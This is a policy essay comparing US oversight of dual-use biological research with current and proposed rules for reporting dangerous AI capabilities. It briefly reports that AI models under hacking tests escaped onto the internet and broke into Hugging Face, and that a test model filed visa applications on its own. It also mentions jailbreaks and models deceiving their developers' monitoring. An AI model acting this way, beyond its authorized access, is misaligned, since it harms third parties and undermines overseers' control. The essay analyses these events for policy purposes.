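# Oversight of dangerous biological research as a precedent for reporting dangerous AI capabilities

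## What the biological rules are, and why they are compared with AI

Dual-use research is scientific work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could also use to do harm. Since 2004 the United States has built up rules for dual-use research in the life sciences, mostly through conditions on federal grants and partly through law. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. While testing a new model, a company may discover that the model could help a user make a weapon or attack a computer network, though nobody has yet used it for either. The history of the biological rules shows what one government asked of scientists in a comparable position and how often it revised those rules.

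### Dual use, by example

A laboratory might alter an animal virus to learn whether it could come to spread among people. Scientists do this kind of work to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. If the experiment shows that the virus could spread, health agencies have a better idea which natural strains to watch. But anyone who wants to start an epidemic also learns that it is possible, and a full write-up might tell them how. The laboratory also now holds a new virus that a technician could catch. A single experiment can therefore raise concerns about both biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse) and biosafety (protection against accidents).

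An early official definition of dual-use research, in the federal health department's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, covered any legitimate biological research that someone might misuse to threaten public health or national security. A great deal of ordinary biology fits that definition. In 2007 the board the charter created proposed a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that one could reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. According to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a review by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, the board wanted to stress that only a small set of experiments should raise serious concern.

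The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably, because it excludes findings that would take years of further work to turn into a weapon. The definition also covers only results that can reasonably be expected, so a complete surprise becomes DURC only when somebody looks at the work again.

"Gain-of-function research" is a looser term that has caused more trouble. It means research that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Gillum, Knight and Vogel explain in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025) that molecular biologists use the term for routine techniques for learning what a gene does, while others use it for the far fewer experiments that deliberately make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect new hosts. People have confused the two meanings in public debate, especially since the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 began.

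Scientists disagree about whether the riskier experiments are worth doing at all, a debate that Gillum and colleagues trace through the literature. Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall argued in 2018 that such work, under strict safety protocols, can provide important insights into viral evolution, disease and vaccines. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued in 2014 that the risk is unacceptable even with such protocols, and Evans has since added that no precaution can fully allow for human error and institutional failure in high-containment laboratories. The case for the experiments depends largely on whether safer work could answer the same questions. Lipsitch and Galvani thought that it often could, for instance by using less hazardous stand-in organisms. Virologists reply that stand-ins often fail to reproduce the infectivity, persistence and host response that the research is meant to explain.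 Nobody can settle this for all experiments at once, which is one reason the government reviewed proposals case by case for years before it resorted to a ban.

### Three strands of oversight

The oldest of the biological rules cover materials. Congress created the Select Agent Program in 1996, after a researcher with ties to white supremacist organizations tried to obtain plague bacteria from a national collection of microbes. At first the program governed only the transfer of 42 listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax mailings that followed, Congress barred certain categories of people from possessing select agents, and in 2002 it added registration and background checks. Registered laboratories must report any theft, loss or release. These duties are legally binding, but they concern how the pathogens are handled. As the National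 Academies point out, the program has no rules on sharing results, although some types of experiment need review before they begin.

DURC policy was an attempt to deal with the knowledge. It began with a committee of the National Research Council, the academies' research arm, led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the committee met between April 2002 and January 2003 to find ways to reduce the threat of biological attack without hindering science. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report, recommended a system of review for "experiments of concern".

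The government's first response was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Histories date the board to either 2004 or 2005. Its charter is dated 4 March 2004, and its first 24 members were appointed on 29 June 2005 and met the next day, according to Relias Media's *Advisory board tackles life sciences issues*. NSABB advises the health secretary, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's main funder of biomedical research) and other agencies with an interest in the life sciences. It cannot forbid an experiment or stop a paper from being published. Its original duties included giving guidance on specific experiments that were novel or especially complex, but that item was removed from the charter in April 2012, after a dispute over two bird-flu papers.

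In March 2012 the government also made DURC a formal policy category and gave duties to the federal agencies that fund research. A companion policy in 2014 gave duties to the universities and companies that do the research, including having a committee, called an institutional review entity, to assess their own scientists' work. Both policies were meant to get research reviewed, and neither banned any of it.

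The remaining strand, review of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, arose more from accidents. These pathogens have been made more transmissible or more virulent and might cause a pandemic as a result. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had a series of serious safety lapses, and in October the White House paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NSABB delivered recommendations in May 2016. The following January the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) recommended that funding agencies review proposals likely to create, transfer or use such pathogens before paying for them. The resulting process is called the P3CO framework, from "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The pause was to last until agencies had such reviews in place. By then, the National Academies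 observe, the main worry about gain-of-function work had shifted from misuse to accident.

Both DURC policy and the P3CO framework depended on federal money, for reasons that go back to the Cold War. In 1982 another committee of the academies examined fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American research, and concluded that for most university work the benefits of openness outweighed the danger. President Reagan made this federal policy in a 1985 directive, under which fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible and the government was to classify federally funded work where national security required control. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive. An agency that wanted milder controls than classification therefore had to write them into the terms of a grant.

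Grant terms bind only institutions that accept the funding. They applied to a Dutch laboratory with NIH funding but not to a foreign laboratory without American money. Within the United States, they did not cover privately financed work at institutions that took no federal funds. The United States therefore had legally binding rules for physical samples of listed pathogens but mostly contractual rules for dangerous knowledge. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because a finding about a model is knowledge and the companies that train the most capable models fund their research largely with private capital.

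### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | Recommended review of "experiments of concern" |
| 2004 | NSABB charter | Set up a federal advisory board, which first met in 2005 |
| March 2012 | First DURC policy | Gave oversight duties to federal funding agencies |
| 2014 | Second DURC policy | Gave oversight duties to research institutions |
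| October 2014 | Funding pause | Halted federal money for selected gain-of-function research |
| January 2017 | P3CO guidance | Recommended review before funding for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | Unified policy | Joined DURC and pandemic-pathogen oversight, with a start date of 6 May 2025 |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days |
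| 20 July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research; replaced the DURC and P3CO line; left the Select Agent rules in force |

The last three rows need some explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already prepared to carry out the 2024 policy when President Trump signed the executive order, one day before the policy was due to take effect. Preparation had been difficult. At a workshop in October 2024, Gillum and colleagues heard from 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who supported the policy's goals but found its key terms unclear and feared that two institutions would interpret the same text in opposite ways. The participants were not a random sample, but they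 would have had to apply the policy.

The president's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement, and for a clear definition of the research in scope. Its 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025. OSTP approved the replacement policy more than ten months later, and the administration published it on 28 July 2026.

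The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) departs from earlier policies by prohibiting federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as work on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. Agencies can still fund work that only might lead to such research, after a new independent body reviews it. The policy also restricts research abroad. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training to make such research safe, and that prohibiting it also carries a risk.

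Most of this oversight system does not exist yet. The government gave itself 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body, and agencies have until mid-November to issue guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Evidence about how American oversight works in practice therefore comes almost entirely from the Select Agent Program and the policies the government has just replaced.

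### Dangerous capabilities, and three kinds of report

In AI, a dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could materially help cause mass harm, for instance in weapons development or cyberattack. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the most likely to find one, though outside testers may too. People who write about what these companies should disclose often use "report" to mean three different things.

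A capability report is notice to a government that a model has, or may soon have, a dangerous capability. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can help a person with little training overcome an obstacle that normally stops amateur weapon-makers. No crime has taken place, nobody is hurt, and the model may still be on the developer's own servers, months from release. The report would contain only a test result and someone's judgement of what it implies.

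An incident report gives notice of something that has already gone wrong, such as the theft of an AI model, an attack that a user carried out with the model's help, or actions the model took that nobody authorized. The event has a date, and investigators can work out its cause and extent. The Select Agent Program requires this type of report for theft, loss and release.

Vulnerability reports come from software security. A researcher who finds a specific flaw in a program tells the company that maintains it, and the company repairs the flaw, ideally before attackers learn of it. The closest equivalent in AI is a prompt worded to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The developer can block that prompt, but the model keeps the underlying ability, and anyone who finds another such prompt or steals the model can use it. Often the ability is not a defect, because a model that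 is good at finding software flaws is as useful to a network's defenders as to its attackers.

Confusing incidents, vulnerabilities and capability findings causes practical problems. If a law requires only incident reports, a company that discovers a dangerous capability can lawfully keep quiet until someone uses it. If officials treat the discovery as a vulnerability, they will wait for a repair that may never come. Existing AI laws handle the three categories unevenly, and biology has had a similar divide. A stolen vial was always an incident. An experiment that produced a more dangerous virus than anyone intended is much closer to a capability finding if the virus is still safely in the laboratory, and scientists have had separate duties for that case.

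The hard case for AI arises when a developer or tester finds that a model can do something dangerous before any harm has occurred. Someone must then decide whom to tell, how soon, and what should happen next. That person usually works for the company that wants to release the model. Telling too few people leaves the government unprepared, but wider disclosure may alert people who would use the capability. Specialists call this second danger an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known.

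Biology is a natural comparison for AI because researchers in both fields discover dangerous knowledge during legitimate work, before anyone has misused it, and because American officials have spent two decades deciding what to ask of biologists who do. The two subjects have also begun to overlap. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

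## How dangerous AI capabilities are reported now

A frontier developer that discovers a dangerous capability in testing usually has no legal duty to tell a government straight away. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for these companies since 2024, but most duties begin only when something has gone wrong. The US federal government required companies to hand over test results for about a year, until President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. His officials then relied on voluntary agreements until October 2026, when a run of incidents led them to demand notice from the companies.

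### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

A covered developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law lists four kinds of incident:

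- Someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authority, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Most items on this list require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, would not meet the definition if nobody had yet been harmed. The item on deception is broader, but it excludes behavior that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A laboratory test showing that a model can help an amateur build a weapon fits none of the four items.

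SB 53 also requires large developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way the law lists that a model could do so is by giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The summaries are the closest thing to a capability report in the Californian law because they are required even if no harm has occurred.

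The summaries that companies send the state are still some way from being reports of dangerous capabilities. They concern a company's own use of a model, while most of the danger from a weapons capability comes from outsiders who might use the model later. A company could find such a capability in January, judge that its own staff are unlikely to misuse it, and send the state a reassuring summary in April. The state might not learn of the finding until the model's release, when a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments.

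*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning for this design. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then use to check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later laws without fixing rules too early. The report is broadly favorable to SB 53, and some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports. Even so, it says that one of the things California still has to do is get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

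New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives large developers less time, requiring them to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up the same approach in SB 315. Ziosi and colleagues count both SB 315 and New York's law among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

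### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires earlier reporting. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the law presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after learning that it will. A company can often foresee this before training ends, so the Commission may learn of a model well before the public does.

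However, the notice may contain very little about what the model can do. Two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in their usefulness to a weapon-maker, and a computing threshold does not distinguish between them. The act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission's AI Office, before any harm occurs, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Developers have no matching duty to send such alerts.

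Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that sign it have two days to make a first report of an infrastructure disruption, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to theft of a model's weights even if nobody has used them, so the duty is wider than California's.

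The code also requires the most detailed capability report now in use. A signatory gives the AI Office a "model report" by the time it places a model on the European market. The report explains how the company looked for systemic risks, what its evaluations found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the company later has reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable, it must update the report. A dangerous finding after release can therefore require an updated report even if no one has been harmed.

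If a model is unreleased, the company can wait until launch to report the same finding. Companies can also choose not to sign the code, as Meta did when the code came out. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act, but can try to show compliance by other means.

| Duty | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
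| California SB 53: incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Incident |
| California SB 53: internal use | Large developers | The calendar | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Partly capability |
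| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state | $1 million, then $3 million | Incident |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk notice | Providers of general-purpose models | Meeting the systemic-risk condition, or learning that the model will | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Capability, judged mainly by computing |
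| EU AI Act: incidents | Providers of systemic-risk models | A serious incident | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above | Incident |
| EU code of practice: model report | Companies that signed | Placing a model on the market; later, a material change in the risk | By launch; updates within a reasonable time | AI Office | None under the code itself | Capability |

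Three of these duties can inform a government of a capability before it does damage. But the Californian summary covers only internal use, the European notice relies on a proxy for capability, and companies usually submit the model report when they release the product. None of the duties in the table requires a company to report within days that a test of an unreleased model has revealed a dangerous capability.

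### Federal policy, from compulsory test results to agreements

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, briefly required American companies developing the most powerful AI models to report regularly to the government. They had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defense. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

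The order also specified which test results companies had to report until official testing guidance was ready. These included whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. These were capability reports because a company had to submit the results whether or not anyone had misused the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and including work that a company planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

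The arrangement relied on an industrial law from the early Cold War, which was an uncertain basis for a permanent duty to disclose test results. It was also created by a presidential order, which a later president could cancel, and one did. The biological policies have had the same problem, since most were also made without new legislation.

Only testing by agreement remained. The Commerce Department has a small AI center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but does not regulate. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), renamed after Trump instructed officials to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

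In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center assess their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. Under such an agreement, government testers may find a dangerous capability themselves, without waiting for the company to report it. But they can test only the models that companies submit, and only once companies submit them, so the government could be unaware for months of a capability that appears early in training.

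By August the White House had outlined a broader framework for voluntary testing before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The administration kept the text private. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the framework contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The sources also said companies were working largely from memory of drafts they had seen. If so, the companies had a weak basis for a common reporting practice, since they could not consult the text.

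Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, though Trump has called it "morally binding". On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor might well find a dangerous capability, but these commitments cover only what happens within a company and set no deadline for telling the government.

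The December meeting also gave some indication of how findings about AI capabilities now reach the government. The White House repeated a government assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials had evidently learned of the discoveries and judged their danger, as a capability report is meant to let them do, even though the companies had no standing federal duty to report them.

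### The incidents of 2026 and the October statement

The demand for mandatory reporting grew out of two episodes in which AI models being tested acted on outside systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced, when they got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models.

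The victim therefore told the public about the attack before the developer did. OpenAI said it was sharing its findings partly to help people judge "what models are now capable of". Outsiders learned about the abilities of an unreleased model because it had attacked a real company. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to talk of a model "going rogue". In her view, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, with a faulty measure of success and the access they needed. Her point affects who should answer for the attack, and perhaps what investigators should look for, but the government still has just as much reason to want to know what the models can do.

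The later episode did less damage but brought a stronger response. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. When Anthropic reported them, the August applications were at least five weeks old and the May one was more than four months old. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the agency's systems were not compromised.

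On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the news for Axios that the administration would require disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump had created five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the announcement. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarized the force as saying that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, and that this was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The force's statement named no penalty for noncompliance and no means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the AI firms.

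The force's demand covered more kinds of incident than state law does. The visa applications injured no one and involved no stolen weights, so they probably would not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face comes only slightly closer to meeting the Californian definition. A company could therefore have obeyed state law and still failed to meet the federal demand. Like the states, however, the force asked only about events that had already happened.

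### What has followed

Trump's AI task force officially met for the first time on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026). Adopting the charter began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI companies. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including biosecurity and dual-use applications.

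The White House said the system should bring "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals, are vulnerabilities, while breaches and hacks are incidents. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability could be reported only as one of the "other issues". The White House also said the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

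Two days later, Clayton said the force was still considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This is hard to reconcile with the statement of 9 October. Most likely, the force had stated a firm expectation and was looking for a way to make it binding. Companies have reason to comply in any case, since the government is a large customer and can investigate them under other laws. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. So far, none of these steps sets a penalty for reporting late.

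The most detailed federal text came out on 16 October and is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby breaches its operator's explicit or implied limits. The attack on Hugging Face probably qualifies even on Khlaaf's account, because OpenAI had told its models to hack but had meant them to do so inside a test.

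The document also defines a "near-miss" as an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Reports of near-misses would reach the government before any harm occurred and show where a company's controls are weak. But both definitions concern agents that overstep their instructions. Neither covers a model that produces a workable weapon design when a tester asks for one, even though that finding may be far more serious than 20 unfinished visa forms.

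National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to report in two stages. A company should first meet any legal duty to report, including for cyberattacks, and then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and a security center at the National Security Agency. It should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The article's author, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium, expects courts, insurers and business partners to treat these practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If she is right, companies may feel pressure to report incidents well before Congress acts, but they would feel little pressure to report capabilities.

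Progress since then has been slow. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael spoke at a meeting on 12 November of advances toward national standards for reporting safety incidents. It adds that AI companies had often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The officials also discussed how to let operators of banks, power grids and other critical systems report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law already protects some sharing of cyber threat information, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

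### A proposal for reporting capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) is the most direct answer to the lack of a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities. It adapts the private reporting of software vulnerabilities and gives roles to three groups.

Finders are people who come across evidence of a dangerous capability. Many would work for the developer, but outside testers and other researchers could also be finders. A finder sends the evidence to a single coordinator through a compulsory channel, a voluntary one or both. The coordinator collects the reports, decides which deserve attention and passes those on to defenders. Defenders are the agencies and private organizations able to analyze the capability further and respond to it.

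Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can break into a type of control system that water utilities use. Under the proposal, the tester would tell the coordinator, who might ask for the test conditions and compare the result with reports from other companies. If the finding held up, the coordinator would alert the maker of the control system and the officials responsible for water supplies. They could begin repairs before the developer released the model, and the developer might use the model to help find the weak points.

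The scheme's main benefit is that it gives defenders time to finish their work before an attack, whereas an incident report about the water system would arrive afterward. A single recipient of all the companies' reports could also notice that several had found the same ability within a few weeks, which no one company can see.

Reporting to a clearinghouse works less well for dangers that nobody can patch. If a model lowers the skill needed to make a biological weapon, the defenders are public-health agencies and makers of vaccines and diagnostic tests, whose work takes months or years. An early warning still helps them, but the model may be on sale long before they are ready. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of dangerous findings that spies or thieves would want. And a company that expects a report to delay its product has a reason to avoid looking closely, or to describe an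 ambiguous result as harmless. Compulsory reporting addresses the withholding of known findings, but it doesn't stop a company from running fewer tests.

Parts of this system already exist. CAISSI tests models for several companies and invites voluntary incident reports, so it could plausibly serve as coordinator, though receiving and judging a steady flow of capability findings would be a larger job than it has now. NIST has so far kept incident reporting separate from information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, describes incident reporting as formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments aimed at prevention. Under that division, a capability finding falls under information sharing, which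 is informal and has no deadline. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to do further work on reporting needs specific to AI and to update its general guidance on responding to incidents.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go beyond reporting. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and forbid companies to deploy such a model without taking part in the program. Developers would have to hand over information on request, potentially including the model's code and weights, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. The government would then learn of dangerous capabilities through tests it could legally require. But the bill ties that power mainly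 to deployment, and the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

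## What brings research under review: lists, experiment types and predicted outcomes

An oversight rule needs a trigger, which is a test for whether the rule covers a piece of work. Since 2004, American officials overseeing dangerous biological research have used three kinds of trigger, mostly in combination. A list covers only work on the organisms and toxins it names. An experiment-type rule covers work with a certain aim, such as making a virus spread more easily, whatever the organism. An outcome rule also covers work that might have such a result unintentionally, and it usually requires a judgement about how much harm would follow.

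### Seven experiments, then fifteen agents

The Fink report of 2004 identified seven types of experiment that called for review: making a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, making it more virulent, making it more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it escape detection, and turning it into a weapon. The committee did not limit these to particular organisms, so they applied to work on an obscure animal virus as much as to work on plague.

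The government's first DURC policy, in 2012, covered a project only if it involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and at least one of seven listed effects. The National Academies reproduce both lists. The agents included the causes of anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, as well as highly pathogenic avian influenza and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The effects resembled the Fink committee's seven, but officials dropped weaponization as a separate item and added two others: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. The policy covered such recreation only for agents on the list. The 2014 policy for universities and companies had the same scope.

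The list made the policy easy to apply, since a biologist who worked with none of the 15 agents knew that it did not cover their work. But the list left large gaps. It contained no coronavirus, although SARS had spread internationally nine years earlier. Officials addressed some of the gaps through separate measures, in response to dangers that had already made the news. From February 2013, the federal health department gave special review to funding requests for one kind of experiment, which might enable H5N1 avian influenza to spread between mammals through the air. The funding pause of 2014 then named influenza, SARS and MERS.

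### From named agents to pandemic potential

The 2017 P3CO framework defined the pathogens it covered by their properties, not by name. It applied to pathogens that scientists had enhanced and that would probably be both highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. This definition could cover a previously unknown virus, but it excluded any virus that spread very easily and killed few of the people it infected.

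COVID-19 showed why it mattered that the rules excluded less lethal pathogens. NSABB began to reconsider the rules in January 2020 but paused so that its members could work on the pandemic, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times. When the board resumed, it proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate because COVID-19, though far less lethal than smallpox or Ebola, is so contagious that it did enormous damage (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board also discussed software that might be used to find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

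Some scientists thought the board's proposals went too far. Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* argued that they were vague about which pathogens and experiments they covered, and that scientists and their institutions would therefore avoid too much research, some of it important. The final policy of May 2024 covered more studies than the old rules but was narrower than the proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

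The 2024 policy divided the work into two categories. Category 1 succeeded DURC. Research still had to meet tests for both agent and effect, but the list of agents was much longer and included all select agents and many other pathogens that require high containment. Category 2 succeeded the P3CO framework and covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". The drafters preferred this phrase because "gain of function" was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They also lowered the severity threshold, so that a pathogen capable of spreading uncontrollably could qualify if it would probably cause moderate disease.

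The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of federal policy, gave the 2024 version an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways", as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported. He wanted stricter rules, yet the policy he found clearer still relied partly on a list.

### The 2026 definition

The July 2026 policy has no list of agents. Its seven outcomes are almost word for word the seven effects of 2012. The main change is that they now apply to any "biological agent", which the U.S. Government defines as any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. The definition also covers microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. The first outcome, making an agent more harmful, includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

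The seven outcomes alone would cover a great deal of routine microbiology, but the work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy explains this phrase as a substantially negative effect on a critical area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples are an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. An information hazard can also count, so a project might meet this condition because of what others could learn from it, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

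The policy describes the required likelihood differently for the funding ban and for outside review. The ban extends to projects with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, while a project that "could potentially" lead to one counts as potential DGOF research and goes to outside review. The policy gives no numerical probability for either phrase, but it defines a third, "has the potential", as meaning that scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that the outcome will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible and highly unlikely.

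This definition is of limited help. The policy uses "could potentially result in" to describe potential DGOF research but never states that the two phrases mean the same thing, although that is the natural reading. It also instructs scientists to halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", so they must estimate the chance that something has a chance of happening. A footnote adds that people should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines or treatments against its possible harms. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every biological fact about a project and still disagree about whether it is "dangerous", because they value the benefit differently.

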